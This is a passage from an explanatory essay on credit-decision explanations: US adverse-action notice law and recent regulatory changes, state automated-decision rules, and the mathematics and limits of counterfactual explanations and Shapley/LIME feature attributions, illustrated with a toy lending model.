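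European courts had to decide whether a bureau's score or the lender's refusal was the decision that someone must explain. US law requires explanations of both, which the lender sends. The drawback is that a letter with as many factors as each explanation allows could list nine, from two different models, which is more than twice the number the CFPB thinks helpful.

### Models that the lender cannot explain

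Regulation B was developed when most scoring systems were easy to understand. By 2022, some lenders had trouble identifying the reasons for a refusal because their models were so complicated. The CFPB responded in Circular 2022-03 that the duty to explain is the same for every technology. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and its failure to understand its own model is no defence.

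In a footnote, the CFPB pointed out that post-hoc explanations, which lenders commonly use for such models, only approximate them. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". If taken seriously, this means the duty to explain limits which models a lender may use. But the circular doesn't define a valid approximation, and defining one is hard. A lender can test whether a named factor affects the output at all. Whether it was a *principal* reason depends partly on the comparison group, so there is no single correct ranking of factors to check against.

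The CFPB issued a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), in September 2023. It said that lenders with complex models may not rely on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms when those reasons don't accurately or specifically identify the lenders' actual reasons. Under an existing comment on the forms, ticking the nearest available reason already wasn't enough, but the CFPB now wanted more detail about unusual data. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped couldn't just cite "purchasing history" and would have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods.

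Another law firm, Skadden (2024), noted that the sample forms require nothing like this. One of their standard reasons is an unsatisfactory record of making payments on time, without mention of any particular payment. This is inconsistent, but there is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Most people can work out what a poor payment record means, whereas "purchasing history" could mean almost anything. Someone given that reason can neither change the relevant habit nor tell whether the lender has used her shopping as a stand-in for her religion or national origin.

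On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) reports that the agency cited a general policy against guidance that adds to compliance burdens and a plan to leave more enforcement to others. The CFPB didn't argue that any of the documents misstated the law, and it said it might reissue some of them after a review.

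The withdrawal changed less than it might seem to, because the circulars never bound lenders. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The binding rules are in the statute and Regulation B, which remained in place along with the official interpretation. These rules still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for lenders whose models are hard to understand. The main conclusion of Circular 2022-03 follows fairly directly from them. The demand for shop-by-shop detail has weaker legal support, because it depends on how a court reads the word "specific".

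Lenders may feel less pressure in practice, because the CFPB told them it didn't intend to prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce federal credit laws, and applicants can sue under ECOA. But an applicant who is given two vague reasons has no easy way to find out whether they are accurate.

### Notices and the end of the effects test

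A change to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 left section 1002.9 alone but matters more for the anti-discrimination purpose. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it to. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't reasonably meet as well. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the amended regulation states that ECOA provides for no such test. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

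Suppose benefit offices often pay late, so people on public assistance miss more payments than other borrowers who are equally able to repay. The twelve-month rule would then turn away a disproportionate share of them. Under the old regulation, an applicant or her lawyer could learn from a notice that named "months since last missed payment" which rule to investigate, though the notice proved nothing by itself. Under the new regulation, they would also have to prove what the lender intended. The notice is little help with that, because the lender doesn't have to say why it uses the factor.

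The change is especially significant for machine learning because a model can pick up a proxy from its training data without anyone at the lender wanting it or knowing about it. Such a proxy appears lawful under the wording of the amended interpretation. The case would be less clear if the lender discovered the proxy and kept using it, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

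The notice can still help expose deliberate discrimination, because it commits the lender to a reason. If the lender rejects a woman because of her debt but has approved men with similar applications and more debt, the stated reason begins to look like a pretext. This use depends heavily on whether the stated reasons are faithful to how the decision was made. A lender that calculates its reasons with a post-hoc method can reply, perhaps truthfully, that the mismatch was an inaccuracy in the method.

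Supervisors could look for unequal effects without relying on notices, but the CFPB has stopped doing so. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Courts may still restore the old test. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the new rule. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another suit in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which helps represent the plaintiffs. Courts also interpret ECOA for themselves and needn't accept the CFPB's reading. Disparate impact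 claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some states' laws. A notice that names a neutral factor can still help applicants identify those claims.

### Colorado and California

Two states will add explanation duties on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's broad 2024 AI law (SB 24-205), which had never taken effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned at the time that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law. California's duties come from final regulations on automated decisions under its consumer privacy act.

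Colorado's law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about credit, employment, housing or several other matters, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can request more information, including the system's name and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then have factual errors corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision.

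Those provisions don't require the company to tell the applicant which factors counted against her. The human reviewer must have access to the "principal factors used to generate the output", but she has no right to see them. The company may withhold trade secrets but must tell her if it does. Federal credit notices therefore give the more useful reasons, while Colorado law adds an account of the system's role and the chance of a review. A lender may combine the two notices in one letter if the letter meets both sets of requirements.

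The state attorney general must adopt rules on the details by 1 January, and published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Businesses had already asked for more time to comply. In the draft's cover letter, the office replied only that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a statement isn't binding and that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect.

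California requires more explanation of how the system works, but in fewer cases. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states and explains that California's rules cover only systems that replace human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers the other evidence and has authority to change the decision. Where they do apply, a person can ask how the system processed her information to generate its output. The business must give her the parameters, the output and an explanation of how it used the output. For our applicant, that might well mean the formula, the 20 points and the pass mark, which is close to what the European courts require.

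However, she may not be able to use this right against a bank, and would then have only the two lines in her federal notice. California's privacy act exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, which includes much of what financial institutions collect from loan applicants.

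## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, an idea already familiar to lawyers and computer scientists. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people should get such a statement on request about any automated decision, whether it went for or against them. Their standard example is a letter telling someone with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan.

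### The nearest application that would have succeeded

There is no end of true counterfactuals about our applicant. An income of 40 would have got her the loan, and so would an income of 400. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that gives the desired result. Starting from her data x, a program searches for new data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

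Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new data, y′ is the output she wants (40 points), and d is the distance between the new data and her own. The weight λ controls how much the gap between f(x′) and y′ counts. The program raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to 40. This search is much like training a model, except that the program adjusts the data instead of the model.

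The distance has to combine euros with months. The 2017 paper suggests dividing each change by that feature's spread in a set of data, such as the lender's past applicants, and adding up the results:

d = change in income / spread of income + change in debt / spread of debt + change in months / spread of months

Each change counts as a positive number, whether the value rises or falls. The spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of everyone's distance from the median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 120, the median is 30 and the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 90, so the spread is 10. It would still be 10 if the highest income were 1,200.

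Suppose the lender's spreads are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 12 for months.

| Change that would bring approval | Size of change | Distance with spreads of 10, 4 and 12 | Distance if the spread of income is 25 | Distance without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 30 to 40 | 10 | 1 | **0.4** | 10 |
| Debt falls from 10 to 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | **5** |
| Months without a missed payment rise from 6 to 12 | 6 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 6 |

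With the original spreads, the nearest change is to wait six months, so the lender would advise that in her letter. If another lender used the same formula but its customers' incomes varied more, with a spread of 25, it would advise her to change her income instead. Without scaling, the nearest change is in her debt, but only because the lender records money in thousands of euros. If it recorded money in single euros, the debt would have to change by 5,000, and waiting would again be the nearest change.

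All three statements are true of the model, and anyone with access to it can check each one by running it once. The lender chooses among them. With the recommended distance, that choice depends on how much other people's incomes vary, which has little to do with how hard it would be for her to earn more.

The lender must also choose whether to add the scaled changes directly or square them first. Adding them directly favours changing as few features as possible. If our applicant couldn't wait, a lender using this method would advise her to raise her income to 40 and leave her debt unchanged. A lender that squared the changes first would advise an income of about 36.1 and a debt of about 8.05, which is harder to explain in a letter.

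Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student, whose predicted grade was slightly above average, had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With an unscaled squared distance, the nearest change lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the recommended distance, it lowered the exam score to 34 and left the grade average unchanged. For two other students, the unscaled distance produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

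### Further requirements for useful advice

Researchers have added requirements to keep such results out of people's letters. One is feasibility, usually called actionability. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) explain in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that the search should leave out features people can't change, such as age or race. For our applicant, it should also allow the months since her last missed payment to go up but not down.

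A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that the new data could describe a person who might exist. In research on images, changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network put a picture in a completely different class. Formally these are excellent counterfactuals, because a tiny change alters the result, but they don't explain anything to a human reader. Wachter and colleagues conclude that describing a possible situation is at least as important as describing a close one.

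They also recommend giving several diverse counterfactuals. If the lender told our applicant about all three changes, she could choose for herself. But a model with hundreds of features could produce far more options than fit in a letter, and the lender would still choose which to include.

Limiting counterfactuals to feasible changes can hide evidence that a decision depended on race. In the law school example, the nearest changes for the two black students included becoming white. One of them would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 "and you were 'white'". The student can't act on this, but it shows that the network's output depended on race. If the developers had excluded race from the search because nobody can change it, the letters would have left out this evidence, but the network would still have used race. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden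 Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such counterfactuals may mislead people into thinking that the result depended on things under their control. Even when race is included in the search, a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The white students' counterfactuals never mentioned race, although they came from the same network.

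### The case for leaving the model closed

The main argument of the 2017 paper is that a company can explain a decision without opening the "black box". Large neural networks can have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. There may be no account of such a network's internal logic that an ordinary applicant could follow, and a law that required one could rule out many standard methods. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it describes only inputs and outputs. It also reveals little about the model to competitors, and a computer can produce it automatically.

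This is a good argument when the goal is recourse. A counterfactual is faithful however complicated the model is, because the lender gets it by running the actual model on different data. A post-hoc explanation that approximates the model has no such guarantee. But a counterfactual is faithful only to the model's output for one imaginary applicant, so it would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice on its own. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to understand how a system works, and don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

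### How hard it is to find the nearest change

The 2017 paper also describes counterfactuals as simple to compute. Finding some change that would change the decision is simple, but finding the smallest one can be extremely hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the proven results on this.

With three features, the search takes a few divisions. With fifty yes-or-no features, there are about a million billion possible applicants, too many for a program to try. If the model is a formula that just adds up points, the program can instead compare how many points each change adds per unit of distance. Fast methods also exist for a single decision tree and for models in which raising a feature can never lower the score. For neural networks and for large collections of decision trees, which are popular for data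 in tables, the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can in general guarantee even a nearly best answer when features are yes-or-no. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, averaged decision trees and nearest-neighbour models (which judge a case by the most similar past cases). No such method can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best value of the 2017 paper's sum, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

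The extra requirement that a counterfactual be plausible can make the search hard even for a formula that adds up points, at least if a neural network checks plausibility. For models in which raising a feature never lowers the score, finding one counterfactual is easy but listing them all is hard.

These results concern the worst case, and most of them assume yes-or-no features. Little is known about continuous features such as income. In practice, lenders can use search methods that usually find a reasonable counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the nearest. These methods can also miss obvious answers. A common one follows the slope of the score, but our applicant's score stays flat from month 6 to month 11 and then jumps by 20 points, so the slope at her starting point doesn't show that waiting would raise her score.

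The difference between finding *a* change and finding the *smallest* one matters for the wording of a law. If a statute required lenders to state the smallest change that would have brought approval, many couldn't be sure they were complying, and a regulator couldn't easily detect violations. If it required only a change that would have been enough, running the model once would show whether a lender had complied. Artelt and colleagues similarly suggest settling for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. They conclude that some types of model are unsuitable where an application needs the best one.

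### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues criticize both counterfactuals and the principal reasons in US credit notices, because each highlights a few features and omits the rest. They argue that this helps the applicant only under assumptions that often don't hold.

The advice assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to something she can do, but "Raise your income to 40" describes a result rather than an action. She could ask for a raise, take on more hours or look for another job, and each of these may change other features too, as selling her car did.

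When a lender chooses which change to recommend, it assumes that it can tell from the data alone which changes are comparable. One lender might scale the data so that 5,000 dollars of extra income equals another year in the same job, while a competitor might set the figure at 10,000. A more sensible measure would be how much money, effort or time the change would take the applicant. But one person may get a raise by asking while another needs years, and the lender doesn't know which is true of this applicant. To find out, it would have to learn about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy.

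The advice also doesn't account for the applicant's concerns beyond the loan. If she learns that staying longer in her job would help her get the loan, she might turn down a new job with better health insurance.

Finally, it assumes that the outcome is yes or no, but lenders also set interest rates. Suppose our lender charges 12 percent to people who score 40 and 6 percent to those who score 60. Waiting six months would raise the applicant's score to 40 and get her a loan at 12 percent. To get the 6 percent rate, she would also have to cut her debt to 5, which gives 60 − 20 + 20 = 60. A lender that mentions only the wait has said nothing false, and it earns more if she follows the advice. No law discussed so far specifies which of the two outcomes the lender must explain.

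Several of these objections can be partly answered. Wachter and colleagues had pointed out that a counterfactual can change several features at once, and that it shows which data influenced the past decision even if it fails as a guide to the future. Some changes are harder for an applicant than others, and a better answer to that problem is to let her try out changes herself, so the lender needn't guess which are easy for her. Credit Karma already offers a simulator that shows how various actions might affect a credit score. But people who can test enough changes can reconstruct the model, so Barocas and colleagues expected companies to refuse to offer such tools.

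At a minimum, they say, lenders should disclose how they generate their explanations. The lender would then also tell our applicant in its letter that it picked the change that was smallest relative to the differences among its customers, which might at least warn her that there are others. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Such a duty would directly address the lender that keeps quiet about the cheap loan.

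### What a counterfactual seems to promise

Suppose our applicant follows the advice and waits six months, but in the meantime her debt rises from 10 to 11. She now scores 60 − 44 + 20 = 36, and the lender refuses her again. The letter was true, but it described someone who had waited and was otherwise the same. Searching for the nearest change makes this problem worse, because that change tends to bring the applicant only just to the pass mark, with no points to spare.

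*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) analyses what readers are likely to infer from such letters. Its example is a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account who learns that 14,000 would have been enough and plans to save 5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that having more than 14,000 won't hurt her (monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and some of her other details have changed (stability of the counterfactual). She may also think that the same change would work for people like her (stability around the input). A counterfactual alone doesn't support any of these conclusions.

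The toy formula is monotone, since more income or less debt never lowers the score. Other models may not be. Barocas and colleagues describe one that favours people with two to four years in their current job over people with five or more. But the toy formula's advice isn't stable under small changes to the input. An applicant with an income of 29 and otherwise identical data would reach only 38 points by waiting.

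Günther and colleagues also prove a more general result about when an explanation is informative, meaning that it narrows down how the model might behave on other people, beyond what the decision itself reveals. If all we know about the model is that its output varies continuously, a bare counterfactual is not informative, because it fixes the output at only one point. A continuous function can pass through that point and still take any values at any finite number of others. Adding a guarantee that more of one feature does no harm doesn't help, because this only fixes the output along a line, and real applicants will practically never lie on it. The counterfactual becomes informative if the lender also states a region, with a range for every feature, in which the result stays the same. Continuity is a very weak assumption, and somebody who knows that a lender just adds up points can infer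 much more. But an applicant usually doesn't know what kind of model the lender uses.

One proposal is for companies to add an "explanation card" in plain language. A card for a decision tree trained on German credit data advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It says this advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the person doesn't open a checking account. It also says that housing makes no difference, but that changes in other features, such as the person's job, may alter the decision. Another card, for a model that predicts income, advises getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week. It guarantees the result only if the person's education doesn't exceed a master's, which means a doctorate might count against them, something few people would suspect without the card.

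A card for our applicant could be short:

> You would qualify 12 months after your last missed payment if your income is still at least 30 and your debt is no more than 10. More income or less debt would not count against you. If your debt goes up by 1,000 euros, you will need 2,000 euros more income to make up for it. Another missed payment would restart the 12 months.

This is much better than the bare counterfactual, and it would have warned her about the extra debt. It also reveals more of the formula, which some lenders will dislike. Computing the region is easy for a decision tree, since every branch on the way to a decision sets a limit on some feature. It can be much harder for other models, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, includes work on computing whole regions of counterfactuals. Sometimes the region will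 be tiny, and an accurate card would then show that the advice is nearly worthless. Günther and colleagues think cards could help companies meet the AI Act's explanation duties, but they leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misreadings.

### When the lender changes its model

Even if an applicant keeps everything else the same, the lender's rule may change. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and advice such as reducing a debt can take months to carry out. Suppose the new model subtracts 4.2 points per thousand euros of debt instead of 4. If our applicant has waited, she scores 60 − 42 + 20 = 38. If she raised her income to 40 instead, she also scores 38, and if she cut her debt to 5, she scores 39, so this small change has invalidated all three pieces of advice.

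Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated counterfactuals with eight methods on four datasets, one of them about home equity credit, and then altered the models in eight ways. On a breast cancer dataset, 96 percent of the counterfactuals from the 2017 method still worked after small random changes to the network's parameters, but only 50 percent did after retraining on the same data with the same settings and a different random starting point. Across the four datasets, this kind of retraining changed fewer than 5 percent of all predictions. Counterfactuals are probably much more fragile than predictions in general because they lie close to the boundary between yes and no, where two models are most likely to disagree.

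Some methods recommend a bigger change so that the advice is more likely to stay valid if the model changes. If our applicant waits and also cuts her debt to 8, she scores 48, and she would still reach 40 if the lender subtracted 5 points per thousand euros. But she has to find 2,000 euros that she might not have needed. In the experiments, the most reliable method always recommended the largest changes. Mathematical guarantees gave limited protection. One method with a guarantee against small parameter changes kept 94 percent of its counterfactuals valid under such changes on the breast cancer data, but only 11 percent when the network was retrained from a new starting point.

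More robust advice may also be less fair. Ganesh and colleagues tested three methods for producing it on 39 datasets and found that they steer people towards profiles like those of most successful applicants. These tend to be the majority's profiles, so the methods leave people with fewer options and widen existing disparities between groups.

Advice that is correct when given may not work later. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that even methods designed to be robust become less reliable as conditions such as inflation change, and that stronger trends reduce reliability further. Following the advice can also make it less effective. If many refused applicants simply wait until 12 months have passed, a year without missed payments becomes a weaker sign of reliability, and the retrained model may award fewer than 20 points for it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*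 (2025) sets the standard that advice which would have satisfied the old model must also satisfy the updated one, however much of the new data comes from people who acted on advice.

A system that includes a language model can give different outputs for the same input, even without an update, so a counterfactual about it has to be about probabilities (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*). A lender using such a system could tell our applicant only that waiting would improve her chances.

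Ganesh and colleagues argue that researchers have wrongly left applicants to bear the whole burden of model changes. When a lender retrains, it can usually choose among several models that are about equally accurate but give different decisions for some individuals, which is known as predictive multiplicity. The lender could choose a model under which more of its earlier advice still holds. It should lose little accuracy by doing this, though it would have to keep a record of its advice and train more than one candidate model.

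Wachter and colleagues had mentioned two more direct solutions. The lender could keep the old model for people who received advice based on it, or agree by contract to approve them if they meet the stated terms by a set deadline. Barocas and colleagues read this as arguing that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which goes further than the original suggestion. A binding promise would protect our applicant completely against a change of formula, but the lender would bear the risk that her circumstances no longer justify the loan. Lenders would probably respond by setting stricter terms or short deadlines. None of the European or American rules described so far obliges a lender to approve someone because she followed its advice.

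## Feature attributions: how much each factor counted

A feature attribution concerns the application the applicant actually made, not the hypothetical one a counterfactual describes. It divides the gap between her score and a comparison score, called the baseline, among the features. US lenders already do something like this when they pick the principal reasons for a notice.

For a formula that only adds up points, the calculation takes a few subtractions. Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 42 and an average debt of 8, and 90 percent of them have gone at least 12 months without missing a payment. Their average score is 84 − 32 + 18 = 70, which is 50 points more than our applicant's 20. Her income is 12 below average, and each unit of income is worth two points, so income accounts for 24 of the missing points. Her debt accounts for 8. Her payment record accounts for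 the other 18, because applicants get an average of 18 of the 20 possible points and she gets none.

Now suppose the lender compares her with people who scored just above the pass mark. Their average income is 32, their average debt is 6, and only 10 percent of them have gone 12 months without missing a payment. That low percentage is plausible because most people who get the extra 20 points pass easily. The group's average score is 64 − 24 + 2 = 42.

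| Feature | Contribution compared with all applicants | Contribution compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | **−24** | −4 |
| Debt | −8 | **−16** |
| Months since last missed payment | −18 | −2 |
| Total | −50 | −22 |

The main reason for her refusal changes from income to debt, which was the least important feature in the first comparison. Both columns accurately reflect the formula, and US regulators accept both baselines. The first column explains why she scored so much lower than a typical applicant, and the second explains why she was refused when others were narrowly approved. The second explanation seems closer to what a refused person wants to know, but the numbers mean little to her unless the lender tells her which comparison it made. Germany's new duty to disclose weights has the same problem if "weighting" means each criterion's share of a personal score.

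The baseline also affects whether she can find a mistake. Suppose again that a credit agency recorded the wrong date for her missed payment, and that the lender lists two reasons. If the lender compares her with all applicants, it will name her income and her payment record, so she might check the date. If it uses the other baseline, it will name her debt and her income, which give her no reason to check the date.

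### Sharing out a joint effect

The subtractions work because each feature has its own points. Suppose the lender now deducts another 12 points from anyone who has both an income below 35 and a debt above 8. Our applicant's score falls from 20 to 8. The baseline is a single successful applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and a year without missed payments, who still scores 80.

We can turn his application into hers one feature at a time, but the order matters. If we change his income first, the score drops by 20 points. Changing his debt then lowers it by another 32, because the penalty now applies. If we change his debt first, the score drops by 20, and changing his income then lowers it by 32. Changing the payment record lowers the score by 20 at any stage.

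In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of how partners should divide what they earn together. He averaged each partner's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Here, income comes before debt in half of the six orders, so income and debt each get −26, the average of −20 and −32. Each therefore carries 6 points of the penalty. The payment record gets −20, and the three contributions add up to the whole gap of −72.

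The general formula for the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S runs through every set of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For her income, the four possible sets give:

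| Features already changed (S) | Weight | Effect of then changing income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/6 | −20 |
| Debt | 1/6 | −32 |
| Months | 1/6 | −20 |
| Debt and months | 2/6 | −32 |

The weighted sum is −156/6 = −26.

The case for this rule is that it is the only way of dividing the gap that satisfies four axioms. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list them as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Efficiency means that the contributions add up to the whole gap. Symmetry means that two features with the same effect in every combination get the same share. Dummy means that a feature that never changes the result gets zero. Additivity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two.

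The axioms don't select a baseline, however, and the penalty needn't split evenly. Suppose the lender compares her with all applicants, of whom half have a debt above 8, a tenth have an income below 35, and 5 percent have both. Her income then carries 8.1 points of the penalty and her debt only 3.3, roughly because a low income is the rarer of the two. (The average applicant loses the remaining 0.6.)

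An even split can also mislead her about what to do. If she cut her debt to 5, like the successful applicant's, she would gain 32 points, although her debt's contribution is only −26. The penalty applies only when both conditions hold, so removing either one removes all 12 points.

### SHAP and LIME

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied Shapley values to machine learning in a method called SHAP, which has become one of the most popular explanation tools. SHAP usually uses a whole population as the baseline. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of features, and twenty features have more than a million, so the software normally approximates the answer from a sample.

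Lenders can avoid the approximation by grouping features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's features into six blocks, so that 64 runs of the model give exact values for each comparison applicant. But a large contribution from the block on revolving credit doesn't show whether the trouble was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The paper compares refused applicants with people who passed narrowly, and it tries two ways of choosing those people. Neither way follows from Shapley's rule, according to the paper.

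*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a single imaginary applicant as its baseline, with every feature set at the 75th percentile. In its worked example, the length of the person's credit history accounts for about 60 percent of the gap between the model's outputs for the person and the baseline, and recent credit inquiries account for about 31 percent. The person's average balance is also far from the baseline's, but it contributes little because the model gives it little weight. A lender that looked only for the applicant's most unusual features would have picked the wrong reason.

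LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, works differently. It invents applicants close to the real one, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple additive formula to the results. The closer an invented applicant is to the real one, the more weight it gets. In symbols, LIME chooses the intercept a and the slopes b that make this sum as small as possible, usually with an extra term that keeps the slopes small or few:

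Σ over invented applicants z of w(z) × [ f(z) − a − b₁z₁ − … − bₙzₙ ]²

The slopes are the explanation. For our applicant, under the original formula, LIME would give slopes of close to 2 points per thousand euros of income and −4 per thousand euros of debt. The slope for her payment record depends on how LIME invents and weights the other applicants. If they all have between 1 and 11 months since their last missed payment, none of them gets the 20 points, and the slope is zero. If LIME spreads them evenly from 0 to 24 months with equal weights, the slope is 1.25 points a month. She would then expect six months of waiting to add 7.5 points, when it would add 20.

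Lenders can measure how well the simple formula fits. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median R² of 0.545 for LIME, so in a typical case the formula accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the model's output near the person. In about a fifth of the explanations, it accounted for less than half. SHAP's contributions added up to the gap almost perfectly in all 3,240 tests, but the paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence for SHAP, because the method guarantees it.

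### When features go together

To calculate v(S) with a population as the baseline, SHAP has to fill in the features not in S. There are two common ways to do this. Interventional Shapley values take the missing features from randomly chosen applicants. Conditional Shapley values take them only from applicants who match the person on the features in S.

The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose the application form also asks for the applicant's rent, which the lender's formula ignores, and that rent always rises exactly in line with income, while neither is related to debt or payment record. Compared with all applicants, the interventional version gives her income −24 and her rent zero. In the conditional version, her rent reveals her income, so fixing either one lowers the expected score by 24, and the two features share the contribution at −12 each. The dummy axiom doesn't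 prevent this, because it applies to v(S), not to the formula.

That result is hard to defend in a letter to her, because the lender never used her rent. US law allows a lender to cite only factors it actually scored, which favours the interventional version. The conditional version may be more useful to an auditor. If a model doesn't use ethnicity but uses a feature that closely tracks it, conditional values can attribute part of the result to ethnicity, which is a reason to investigate.

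The interventional version also has a weakness, which is that it may run the model on a person who doesn't exist, such as one with an income of 30 and the rent of somebody who earns 120. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features are always equal. Changing what the model does when they are unequal changes real people's Shapley values but not their predictions. Software packages still mostly use this version because it is much easier to calculate.

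"Interventional" means changing the model's inputs, not the applicant's life. Neither version accounts for the fact that earning more might also help her pay off debt. Doing so would require a causal graph of her circumstances.

### What a contribution leaves out

The applicant can't tell from a contribution how far a feature has to change. Under the original formula, when she is compared with applicants who just passed, her debt contributes −16, more than any other feature. If she cut her debt to that group's average of 6, its contribution would be zero, but she would score only 36 and the lender would refuse her again. Her payment record contributes only −2 in the same comparison, yet waiting six months would get her the loan. That contribution is small because few people in the comparison group had the 20 points either.

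A feature with a contribution of zero can still affect the score. If her debt were 8, the average for all applicants, it would contribute nothing in that comparison, but every thousand euros she paid off would still add four points.

A feature can count in someone's favour even when more of it would lower their score. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that scores two to four years in the current job higher than five or more. A person with four years may well get a positive contribution for it, although one more year would lower the score.

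Readers are likely to draw these conclusions anyway. An applicant who sees "outstanding debt" on a US notice will naturally assume that less debt would help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the purposes of such notices affect what a faithful explanation must disclose and what readers may take it to mean.

### A theorem about guessing from attributions

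With the toy formula, anyone who knows the baseline can work out the points from the contributions. A debt 2,000 euros above average contributes −8, so each thousand euros of debt takes four points off the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of inference is not guaranteed to work for complex models.

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the gap between the person's output and the baseline's average output:

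φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the contribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the person.

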